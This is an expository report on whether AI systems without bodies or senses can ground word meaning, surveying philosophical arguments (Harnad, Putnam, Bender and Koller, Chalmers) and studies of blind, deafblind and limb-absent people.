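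An exception arises when a Web page is connected to physical devices. Suppose an agent can turn up the heating in a house through a Web page and read the room temperature from the same page. The temperature reading rises because the room is warming, so the feedback loop includes the physical room, as a thermostat's does. This agent can act on the world and sense the result, though only in one respect. As with the rain gauge, this ability comes from the devices, not the Web.

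In 2024 the neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo and his colleagues, including Karl Friston and Andy Clark, raised a different objection. They work on *active inference*, a theory that the brain predicts what it will sense as a result of its own actions. Living things act to stay alive and keep testing their predictions as they do so. Pezzulo and his colleagues argued that this is essential to real understanding, and that generative AI systems miss it because they learn passively from data. The order of learning also differs, since a child pushes cups off tables before it can read about broken cups, while a Web agent has usually learned from a vast amount of writing about broken cups before it takes any action, and then it can act only on pages. Developers can also train agents by trial and error on websites, which answers part of the objection, but these agents test their predictions about websites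 rather than about physical objects such as cups.

### Whether anything is at stake for the agent

A bacterium that doesn't find food dies, but nothing happened to Phenomorph when it missed its keywords. Enactivists, who tie the mind to a living creature's activity, think that a loop is not enough unless the system has something like survival at stake. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that even the ability to stay alive is not enough, because it only separates living from dying. Conditions can be better or worse for an organism because it can respond as they worsen, before they kill it. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied this to artificial intelligence in 2009, arguing that besides having sensors and motors in a loop, a system must produce and maintain itself and adjust its behavior to the conditions under which it can survive.

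Ma and Narayanan's imaginary agent fails this test partly because they assume, in a footnote, that its computation and energy are essentially free. If the agent instead had to pay for its server out of its earnings, and the hosting company switched it off when the money ran out, a low balance would be a little like hunger, a warning the agent could act on in time.

Bacteria copy themselves and each one can still starve, so the fact that software can be copied is a weak reason to deny that switching it off is death. Etzioni and colleagues listed copying as an advantage of softbots over robots, because a softbot could log in to another machine and start a copy of itself there. Enactivists have a stronger reply, which is that a bacterium builds and repairs its own parts out of what it takes in, whereas the agent would be paying other people to run machines that other people built. The two sides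 mainly disagree about whether that difference matters for understanding, and not only for being alive.

### The embodiment indicator

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories, and they set out the approach again in a 2025 journal article. In their view, the more of these indicators an AI system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. One indicator is embodiment, which a system has if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses that model in perception or control. The definition doesn't mention limbs, flesh or a place in physical space.

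A Web agent could meet this condition, but clicking and reading whatever comes back isn't enough. The agent would have to expect a confirmation after submitting a form, for example, and treat an error page as a sign that the form did not go through. If a shop's total rose, it would have to work out whether it had just added an item or the shop had changed a price. Agents that complete long tasks online behave as though they do this. To be more certain, researchers would have to look inside the network for a model of how the agent's actions affect what it reads.

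Rodney seems to meet the condition too. Its designers described what each of more than forty commands would change and reveal, and Rodney used these descriptions to plan. Butlin and his colleagues would not call Rodney conscious on that account, because a single indicator doesn't settle the matter. But if a UNIX program from the early 1990s qualifies, the indicator requires much less than French or Brooks meant by having a body.

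Butlin and his colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, writing in 2025, doubts this basic assumption and thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his account, the brain's predictions serve above all to keep the body alive by regulating things like heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry. A computer that simulates a storm doesn't get wet, and he sees no reason to expect that simulating a brain would produce experience. A Web agent that perfectly predicted the effects of its clicks would therefore still lack what he considers essential, as would Herbert, even though it had wheels, an arm and a room to move around in.

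## Can words get their meaning from other words alone?

A Web agent that asks somebody in Ottawa about the rain gets another sentence back. That sentence is useful to anyone who already understands language, but it is less clear how a system that starts with no understanding could gain any from text, no matter how much it reads.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined an English speaker who has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. She looks up a word, finds a string of characters she can't read, looks those up and finds more characters. Harnad thought this would be difficult but perhaps possible, because people have deciphered ancient languages in much the same way, using their first language and their knowledge of the world. But he could see no way for someone to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language, and he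 thought a computer that only manipulates symbols faces much the same task.

Harnad called the meaning that people find in a computer's symbols *parasitic* because, like the meaning of a book, it depends on the meanings in readers' heads. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself.

Harnad's own solution begins with the senses. To judge whether two horses look alike, a creature needs only something like a copy of the shape each one casts on its retina. To recognize an animal *as* a horse, it also needs a detector for the features that reliably separate horses from donkeys, giraffes and everything else. Harnad thought that people mostly learn such detectors from experience, and that a neural network could learn them too from labeled examples. A working detector connects the word "horse" to horses without the help of other words.

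Once some words are grounded, definitions can ground the rest. Someone who has learned to recognize horses and stripes can learn from "a zebra is a horse with stripes" what the word means, and could pick out a zebra the first time she saw one. In Harnad's terms, "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Text-only language models are neural networks too, but they don't play the role Harnad gave his network, because they receive only the names of things, while his would receive images along with the names.

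### How many words need direct grounding

On this account, a learner needs direct experience for some words and can get the others from definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues in Harnad's group used real dictionaries to find out how many words a learner needs before definitions can supply the rest. They drew an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps define. If a dictionary defines an apple as a round red fruit, arrows run from "round", "red" and "fruit" to "apple". They then repeatedly deleted every word that no remaining definition used, since each round of deletions left more words unused. About a tenth of the dictionary remained, which they called the kernel.

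A learner needs to know only part of the kernel in advance. Suppose a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big". A learner must already know one of these words to learn the other. The same is true of longer loops, so a learner needs to know at least one word from every loop and can then look up the rest in a suitable order. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues searched for the smallest set of words that breaks all the loops.

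| Dictionary | Words analyzed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge (for learners) | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman (for learners) | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The sets for the two large dictionaries are only close to the smallest possible, because several days of computation were not enough to solve the problem exactly. In all four dictionaries, the grounding set is at most about 1.5% of the words. Each dictionary has an enormous number of different grounding sets of the same size, so a learner could start from any of them.

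On average, people learn the kernel words earlier in life and use them more often than the rest. We would expect this if children learn the kernel words from experience and use them to learn other words. It is only weak evidence that they do, though, because people who write definitions would choose common words anyway.

The numbers are also lower than a real learner would need, because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and treated definitions as unordered lists, without grammar or small words such as "if". Someone who knew only the 373 words would also need to know how English sentences work. The researchers did not claim that anybody learns a language this way. They thought the first words have to come from experience, and that people go on mixing experience with definitions all their lives.

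Words for sensations pose a bigger problem. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues accept that people have to see ochre or smell something acetic to know what the words refer to. But their count doesn't account for this, because dictionaries do define "ochre". In the toy dictionary of an earlier paper from the group, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), even "red" can be removed because other words define it. The count therefore shows how many words a reader needs to follow every definition, but she would need experience of what many more words refer to before she could recognize everything the dictionary defines.

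### Harnad's view of language models

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) put these ideas to OpenAI's GPT-4 in a long typed conversation. He argued that grounding always works from the bottom up. GPT-4 learned no words from experience, so its words have nothing to inherit meaning from, and it is completely ungrounded rather than partly grounded. It can still teach people grounded words. Someone who knows horses and stripes can learn from it what a zebra is, as she could from a printed dictionary.

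Harnad admitted that he was surprised by how much GPT-4 could do without grounding. He suggested that this is partly because language has regularities that appear only in enormous quantities of text. He also limited the grounding problem to content words, which refer to things. A word like "if" refers to nothing, and formal rules can describe its use.

Harnad therefore rejects the substitute claim. In his view, a text-only model can't learn what "water" or "red" means from Web text, or any word that depends on them, however much human experience has gone into that text. But if about a thousand words are enough to start from, as his group's numbers suggest, text can supply nearly all the rest to a system that gets those words some other way. By this reasoning, a language model that learned to recognize what a thousand well-chosen words refer to would have gained grounding for most of its vocabulary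 at once. Harnad himself sets a higher standard, his robot version of the Turing test.

### Putnam's machine and the octopus

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had reached a similar verdict in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and didn't mean to draw him. Putnam then considered a machine that chats about apples well enough to pass for a person. A person who sees an apple can say so, and one who says she will buy apples can go and buy them. Putnam called the links from experience into language *entry rules* and the links from language to action *exit rules*. His machine has neither, so he concluded that it only manipulates the forms of sentences and isn't talking about apples.

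He foresaw the reply that the machine's builders had seen apples. He thought this connection was too weak, because the machine would go on producing sentences about apples in the same way even if every apple disappeared.

An offline language model is very like Putnam's machine. He complains that the machine would keep talking about apples even if they disappeared, but this can't show that its words fail to refer, since historians refer to Julius Caesar, who has been gone for two thousand years. The complaint also does not apply to a computer with a live Web connection. If apples vanished, people would write about it, and a program that searched for news of apples would find out. An agent that orders groceries also has a crude exit rule. Turney's colleagues could fairly point to this as something Web access adds, although the program would depend on other people to observe and act at every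 step. The argument is a problem for "water", "Obama" and "red", but it has little force against "two", because the number two cannot disappear and nobody learns about it by encountering it.

The best-known version of this argument about language models appears in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander reports that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The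 octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Since the octopus in their thought experiment has only the expressions, they concluded that it can't learn the meanings, and neither can a model trained only on text. On this view, Web text can't give a model the meaning of any word, including "two".

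The octopus story turned out to be a poor forecast of what language models would be able to say. The octopus overheard only two people, who had no reason to explain bears to each other. The Web contains a lot of advice about bears, and current language models can repeat and adapt it. Bender and Koller's argument about meaning doesn't depend on the forecast, though, because a system could give good advice without understanding any of it.

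The octopus is also an odd stand-in for a disembodied machine, because it has a body and a lifetime of sensations. It probably knows more about water than the islanders do, but it has had no contact with the particular things they talk about. If the story shows anything, it shows that having a body doesn't help the octopus learn what "coconut" means unless it has encountered coconuts or something like them.

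*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* also bases meaning on intentions. It argues that many expressions have several possible meanings and that only the speaker's intentions settle which one is right. Language models lack intentions of the required kind, it concludes, so their sentences have no meaning. The weak point is that readers usually settle the meaning from context, without access to anybody's intentions. If a model writes that a boat drifted toward the bank, readers take "bank" to mean the side of a river. Defenders of the argument would say that context only helps readers guess what a speaker intended, and that the model had no such intention.

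### Meaning as a word's role among other words

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the assumption, made so far in this report, that words need a link to things. They held that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its *conceptual role*, or how it relates to other concepts. Someone who understands "bachelor" and "widower" knows that a bachelor is unmarried and a widower used to have a wife, and can draw the right conclusions from sentences containing these words. Many meaningful words, such as "unicorn", refer to nothing. On this view, a language model's internal states have meaning if they stand in the right relations to one another, and text is a reasonable place to learn those relations.

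The claim that words can get their meaning from other words alone depends on treating reference to things in the world as optional. The objection is that relations between words leave too much open. For example, a system can learn from text that "left" and "right" are opposites, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart sits slightly to the left. It can answer any question that connects these facts. But if someone swapped the two words everywhere in its training text, the pattern of relations would be the same, so the system could not use that pattern to work out which side is actually the left.

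*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) allows that conceptual role may be enough to give logical words their meaning, since the meaning of "and" is just the conclusions it permits. If a language model learns those conclusions, its "and" could be as meaningful as a person's. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such words are a very small and special group.

"Two" probably gets its meaning from its relations to other words, because two comes after one, makes four when added to itself, and has little else to it. For "Obama" and "water", text supplies a detailed description but arguably no tie to the man or the liquid. For "red", it can supply the color's place among other colors, its links to blood and stop signs, and the fact that people find it warm. Piantadosi and Hill could say that this is most of what "red" means. Anyone who thinks the look of red is part of the meaning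 will disagree.

### Borrowing reference from other people

Another reply accepts that words need a link to things, and holds that language models already have one through the people who wrote their training text. It draws on an argument Putnam made in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like H₂O. Someone on Earth and her exact double there could have the same thoughts and sensations about "water", yet her word would refer to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. Reference therefore depends partly on a speaker's surroundings. It also depends on other speakers. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because others in their community can tell the difference.

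Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this *externalist* view to language models, in effect using Putnam's 1975 argument against his 1981 one. A model's inputs are only strings of text, but those strings have a history. People wrote "Obama" because there was a man with that name, and other people picked up the name from them. A model trained on their writing comes at the end of the same chain. They conclude that this may be enough to connect the model's words to the world, even though the model has never dealt with the world directly.

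This also explains how people refer to most things. Few of us have met Obama and nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, yet we can refer to both. But a chain of copies can't be enough, or a photocopier would refer to Obama whenever it copied an article about him. Philosophers who explain names in this way usually add that each person in the chain must intend to use the name for whatever the previous person used it for. If that is right, the argument works only if language models have something like an intention to follow other people's usage, and critics such as Bender and Koller deny that the models have intentions.

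If the condition can be met, Web text does supply what is missing for "Obama" and "water". It would also let a model refer to red as a blind person does, without knowing what it looks like. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument concerns only reference.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know whether a language model's *internal states* can be about things in the world without anyone interpreting them. Those states are long lists of numbers, or vectors, which is where their title comes from. They complain that people use "grounding" for five different relations. For the word "dog", these are:

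| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own images of dogs, or its movements toward them |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds, including Harnad's own solution, just connect one representation to another. An image of a dog in somebody's head is another representation, and it still needs something to make it an image of dogs. That is a little unfair to Harnad, who said his detectors are connected to horses by a causal link that runs from the animals through the senses to changes inside the learner. But his account supports their point that the causal link provides the grounding, and that it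 may not have to run through a sense organ.

They set two conditions for referential grounding, taken from mainstream theories of how brains represent things:

- *Information.* The internal state must carry information about the thing because of a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. Some cells in the visual part of the brain carry information about edges, because edges make them active.
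- *Selection.* Evolution, learning or training must have kept the state *because* it carries that information. This gives the state a job, and so makes it possible for it to go wrong. When an optical illusion makes the edge cells respond to an edge that isn't there, they are in error, whereas smoke is never mistaken about fire.

In a post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a text-only model could meet both. People write about rain because it rains, so text carries information about rain, and training passes some of it on to the model. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. Selection comes mainly from *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a helpful chatbot. If developers reward accurate answers, the reward depends on how the world is, and training preserves the internal states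 that carry the right information. More tentatively, they think that text prediction alone may be enough in some narrow domains. Models trained only on lists of board-game moves develop internal states that track the position of the pieces, because this helps predict the next move.

It follows that a system doesn't need a body or a camera for its words to have meaning, and that adding one may not help. If engineers attach a language model to a robot merely to translate requests into motor commands, the model's words gain no new connection to the world. Recent robot systems differ because they train on images, movements and success at tasks together, so training keeps the states that lead to useful actions.

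One difficulty is that developers usually reward answers that human raters or other models judge to be accurate, rather than accuracy itself. If everyone involved believes a falsehood about water, training keeps the states that produce it. The function of those states may be to track what people *believe* about water rather than water itself. Turney's page counts raised the same difficulty, because they measured what people wrote about the ocean. The argument is strongest where success doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, such as when a program either runs or crashes.

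Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also adjust a simple industrial controller until its internal states guide it successfully, and that in both cases people decide what counts as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière can probably accept this comparison. They say that having states with content does not make a system a thinker or mean that it understands language, so they could grant that a controller has a little content too. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but says the problem is still unsolved.

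If their account is right, the substitute claim holds for "water" and "Obama", as long as training rewarded the system for getting facts about them right. It can hold for "red" too, because a state can have the function of tracking which things are red even if the system has never seen a color. For "two", conceptual role may already be enough. The account gives much less support to the claim for Turney's program, because no training selected any of its states. The program's connection with the ocean met the information condition at most.

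### Going around the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that language models often give correct answers about the world but deny that this amounts to grounding. They argue that the models get around the grounding problem by using content people have already grounded.

They compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person can consult reliable sources and interpret them. Or she can type the question into a language model and interpret what it prints. In their notation, *h* is her situation, meaning what she knows and wants to find out. P_human(*h*) is the set of conclusions that an ideally careful person could draw from the sources, and P_AI(*h*) is the set of claims she would take the model to be making. The model's answer is sound if

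P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that the model makes no claim that the sources wouldn't support. Anything else counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. (A model that refuses to answer makes no claims, so it is always sound.) People also have a connection that the model doesn't, because someone who wonders what color snow is can go outside and look.

The formula is a useful definition of reliability, but it can't show that models lack meaning of their own. In this framework the user always turns the model's output into a claim about the world, which leaves no room for the model to mean anything by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would object to this step. The point about access to the world is more persuasive for an offline model than for one that reads a rain gauge's feed, which carries current information about rain that nobody has yet interpreted.

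Still, Floridi and colleagues come closest here to the substitute claim as Turney would probably have put it, since they credit the people who wrote the text. They treat "two" and "red" alike because, in their view, a model can get around the grounding problem for any word that people have written about well enough.

### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers asks a more basic question, whether a being could think at all without ever having had senses. An ancestor of his argument is the floating man, imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. This man comes into existence fully grown in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he can't feel them. Avicenna thought he would still be sure of his own existence. But the floating man has senses, even if he isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines a *pure thinker*, which has never been able to sense anything and has no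 mental images.

Chalmers sees no contradiction in a pure thinker that does arithmetic, and he takes this as a reason to believe that one is possible unless something rules it out. Proof that all thinking depends on the senses would rule it out, for example, but he finds no good evidence of such dependence. Psychologists have shown that some human concepts have a sensory basis, but not that all do. If a machine did everything that thinking involves except for some hidden ingredient peculiar to humans, he would count its activity as thinking or as something just as good.

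A pure thinker could have the concepts of number, cause, object, truth and itself. It could even guess at physics by supposing that there are quantities related by certain laws. But it could not fully have concepts like "red", "loud", "painful", "walking" or "dancing", and it would understand space only mathematically. It would also lack the concepts "Obama" and "water", because it has no connection to either. At best it could think of a person or a substance that fits some description.

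Chalmers then considers a *pure thinker/talker*, which can understand and produce sentences but has no other contact with the world. When it receives sentences about Obama's presidency and birthplace, it can start to think about Obama, just as people do when they read about someone in a newspaper. It can come to think about water in the same way. If someone types "that person is hungry", it can even think about that person, by relying on the speaker's eyesight. Language fills most of the gaps but not all. The thinker/talker can use the word "red" knowledgeably and still only partly grasp it, and Chalmers thinks this is also true of words for bodily actions, and arguably of words for space.

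Harnad could object that Chalmers assumes the thinker/talker can understand sentences, whereas Harnad asked how a system could come to understand its first one. Unlike the learner with the Chinese dictionary, the thinker/talker already has concepts such as number and cause and could look for them in the patterns of its input, which partly answers the objection. Whether a language model has such concepts is a separate question. Chalmers says he has answered only the argument that machines can't think because they have no senses.

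Chalmers's discussion of "red" also matters for French's test. In a well-known thought experiment, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she gains a new experience and, according to Chalmers, a new concept. But if she were a perfect reasoner, it isn't clear that she could answer any question about red that she couldn't have answered in the room, though she might answer faster. A text-based system could therefore lack part of the concept without this showing in its typed answers. Chalmers allows that an ordinary person in Mary's place, who can't work out every consequence of what she knows, might well find some questions easier after seeing the color.

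## What do people who lack a sense or cannot move show?

People who have been blind from birth are in a similar position to Mary, who grows up in a black-and-white room in the thought experiment. Almost everything they know about color comes from other people's words or their own reasoning. They provide a partial test of the substitute claim. If language can stand in for an experience, people who never had it should answer questions about it much as everyone else does.

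Blind people learn more about color and light from talk than the philosopher John Locke expected. He thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow while believing that yellow was a texture. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that physical things have colors, that ideas don't, and that only eyes can detect colors. Blind adults also know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and that a glow is steadier and weaker than a flash.

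### What blind people know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online. In the main task, participants sorted 30 cards, each with an animal's name in print or Braille, into piles of animals with similar shapes. They also sorted them by skin texture and by color. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in a group had put the two in the same pile, and then correlated the blind group's results with the sighted group's.

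They also measured how consistently the words matched when sighted people described their own piles. A score of 0 means that no two people used the same word, and 1 means that everyone used the same one.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Uniformity of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.47 |

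Sighted participants made a white pile with polar bears, sheep and swans, and a pink one with pigs and flamingos. The blind group's results showed no such piles. Blind participants knew a lot about size, and 15 of 20 judged elephants bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of 20 sighted participants. But only the sighted group reliably judged bears bigger than cows and giraffes taller than elephants.

### Description or inference

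Blind and sighted people agreed least about color, although color is the easiest of the three properties in the table to put into words. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, we would expect the most agreement about color. Kim and colleagues therefore argued that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is.

The mistakes support this. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 45% said that rhinos do, while nearly all the sighted participants said skin. Anyone who knew only that these animals are mammals might guess the same. Similar reasoning from the fact that sharks are fish gives the right answer. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, which they do, though the scales are too fine to see easily. Most sighted participants said skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an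 ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that a color can be easy to describe even if people don't mention it. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the colors that people mention with the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the most frequent color was not the typical one. White elephants came up more often than gray ones, and only a quarter of all color mentions were of the typical color. This is the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme found on the Web. If blind people hear inconsistent descriptions, they could learn from them and still give inconsistent answers.

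Kim and colleagues reported in *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019) that blind participants who named an animal's color were still more likely to give the typical one. Blind people therefore do not simply repeat the color they hear most often. Someone who hears "this crow is white" can work out that crows usually aren't, and people don't conclude from the name "Red Lion Hotel" that lions are red.

Ostarek and colleagues weakened the original argument, because the low agreement on color no longer shows that blind people ignore descriptions. They were also right that inference needs some facts to start from, since somebody must tell a blind person that a hippo is a mammal. But their counts are evidence against the view that counting is enough, because a program like Turney's, working from those subtitles, would rate elephants as white. The blind participants did better because they interpreted what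 people said.

Researchers have also debated where knowledge of kinds comes from. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) showed that a simple word-prediction program with no machinery for reasoning recovers part of animals' family tree and some of their appearance from text. In *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim and colleagues agreed that language is probably a key source of this knowledge, but pointed out that the program made mistakes no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish.

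### Colors and the reasons for them

In 2021 Judy Kim and her colleagues asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about the colors of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants but nearly all the sighted ones said that bananas are yellow (Barratt 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). But the groups largely agreed about how color works. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same color, and thought this less likely for two books.

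To rule out memory, the researchers also invented objects from a remote island, such as green "Enly" gems that supply power and yellow "Kanpas" that spray chemicals. Participants judged whether the next object of each type would be the same color. The blind and sighted groups again gave similar answers and similar explanations. About half of each group attributed the colors of things like stop signs to convention, and about a quarter said the color made the objects easier to see.

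Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind and sighted people how many colors objects were likely to have, using 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. On average, each blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for the other sighted participants. In both groups, the estimates closely followed how useful many colors would be for the object's purpose. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colors catch a child's attention, while a sighted participant recalled the books at home.

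The question closest to French's own is whether red is heavier than yellow. Sighted people tend to say that it is, although few could say why. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also think so, but less strongly. An association that French would have called subcognitive can therefore reach people through language in a weaker form. His interrogator might detect the difference with a long enough list of questions, but she would learn very little from a single answer.

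The banana question would suit her argument better, and it shows how strict her test is. It could reveal that a blind person lacks something most people have, but nobody would conclude that the blind person can't think. Language models trained only on text can report the colors of common objects, so the missing fact is also easy to find in text.

### Whether the knowledge has the same form

Two people can give the same answer and still store the knowledge differently. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) asked blind and sighted people to express words in silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects that people don't handle. The groups gestured equally often for objects that people do handle, although sighted people tended to add more detail. For a banana, people in both groups might mime peeling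 it, but sighted people were more likely to also mime eating it or draw its outline in the air. The groups were most alike where blind people could rely on touch, which shows that language was not the blind participants' only resource. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) also deals with this reliance on touch.

Blind and sighted people appear more similar in brain scans than in the answers they give. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups differed in how similar they thought various birds were, yet the blind participants' brains had clearly developed areas that specialize in living things. Scans can show that the same areas distinguish animals from places in both groups without showing that those areas store what a crow looks like in the same way. Kim and colleagues made a similar point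 about earlier scans, which compared broad categories such as faces and places. The blind participants in their own study differed from sighted people mainly *within* a category.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for it. Some evidence suggests that they understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do. A language model has no visual area to reassign, and it doesn't start with a brain organized by evolution. Blind people's success with language is therefore only indirect evidence about what a text-based system can do.

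### People who cannot perform the actions they see

Some theories hold that we understand another person's movements by silently imitating them. On this view, when we see someone wave, our brain prepares the same movement, and we recognize the action because we know why we would make it. If so, people born without arms should have trouble recognizing what other people do with theirs.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, found no such trouble in eight experiments. Despite some variation between individuals, people born with missing or very short arms recognized, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people. They also shared a common illusion, in which observers tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it is, unless that position would be awkward for a real arm. They had no such arm to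 imitate with, although psychologists had taken the illusion as a sign of silent imitation. They had somehow learned the limits of a body part they did not have, which is the kind of knowledge French's finger experiment tests.

The same researchers later qualified this. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) compared eight people, five of them from the earlier work, with 27 others. When an actress mimed playing the guitar or cutting with scissors, the eight recognized the action as efficiently as the comparison group. But when they saw only a few moving dots at the actor's joints, they were worse at recognizing arm actions than leg actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that silent imitation helps people hold a hard-to-read movement in mind while they work out what it is. The sample was small and varied, and one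 of the eight had working hands just below the shoulders.

These results count against the idea that understanding an action requires being able to perform it. They are much weaker evidence on whether language can replace a body, because the participants had watched other people use their arms all their lives. The same limit applies to *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, in which some people born with facial paralysis efficiently recognized expressions they couldn't make themselves. The paper acknowledges that they may have developed unusually good vision to compensate.

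### Madeleine

A person who can neither see nor use her hands is a harder test. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described one in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). Madeleine was 60, blind from birth, and had cerebral palsy. Her family had looked after her all her life, and she had never used her hands, even to read Braille. She knew books through recordings and people who read to her. Sacks found her eloquent and very well read.

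Douglas Lenat, who founded the common-sense database Cyc, cited Madeleine against Hubert Dreyfus's claim that common sense depends on having a body and knowing how to get around with it. Lenat argued that she had acquired her common sense from books, so a machine might be able to acquire it from text too.

Dreyfus answered in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that Madeleine did have a body, with an inside and an outside, which other people could move around in the world. She also had physical and emotional feelings, so she could empathize with others and share, to some extent, their way of dealing with things.

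The sociologist Harry Collins, who reviewed Dreyfus's book in 1996, thought its argument confused a community with its members. The bodies of a community shape its language, so a community whose members never sat down would probably have no word for a chair. But one member who has never sat down can learn to talk about chairs perfectly well by spending time with people who sit on them. Collins concluded that an individual needs only as much of a body as it takes to learn a language. This resembles the substitute claim, because the individual relies mostly on other people's bodies.

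In 2006 Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with a version of Turing's game. Color-blind people, who had spent their lives among people who talk about color, pretended to have normal color vision, and judges had great difficulty telling them from people who had it. People without perfect pitch, few of whom had heard this rare ability discussed in detail, were much less convincing when they pretended to have it.

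Dreyfus was right about the facts of the case, but he didn't show that Madeleine's common sense came from her feelings. Collins explains her fluency better, attributing it to immersion in a community. That explanation doesn't support Lenat, though, because a database doesn't take part in any conversation. Madeleine had talked with the people around her for decades, whereas a model trained on Web text has only read what people wrote to one another. A Web agent that asks questions and gets answers is somewhat closer to her position.

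Sixty years of listening had not taught her to recognize things by touch. Her hands could feel normally, but when Sacks first placed objects in them, she couldn't identify any. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach, and one day she grew impatient, reached out and took hold of a bagel. She began to explore everything around her by touch, then asked for clay and became a sculptor. What she had learned from listening may well have helped her progress so quickly.

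### Helen Keller

Helen Keller, Turing's example of a pupil without the usual senses, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. She learned much of what she knew about the world from words that other people spelled into her hand. Her case is probably the best-known evidence of how much a person can learn through language.

But her education began with touch. In her autobiography, she described how her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of her hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other. She recalled suddenly understanding that the word meant the cool stuff running over her fingers. She had also kept a version of the word from before her illness. In Harnad's terms, "water" was directly grounded, and later words could build on it.

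Chalmers also points out that Keller had touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses, and that she was not born deaf or blind. Each of the other people had some sense that could support what they learned through language. Kim and colleagues could not rule out that this is why their blind participants knew more about shape than about color, since the participants had felt round things but had never experienced white.

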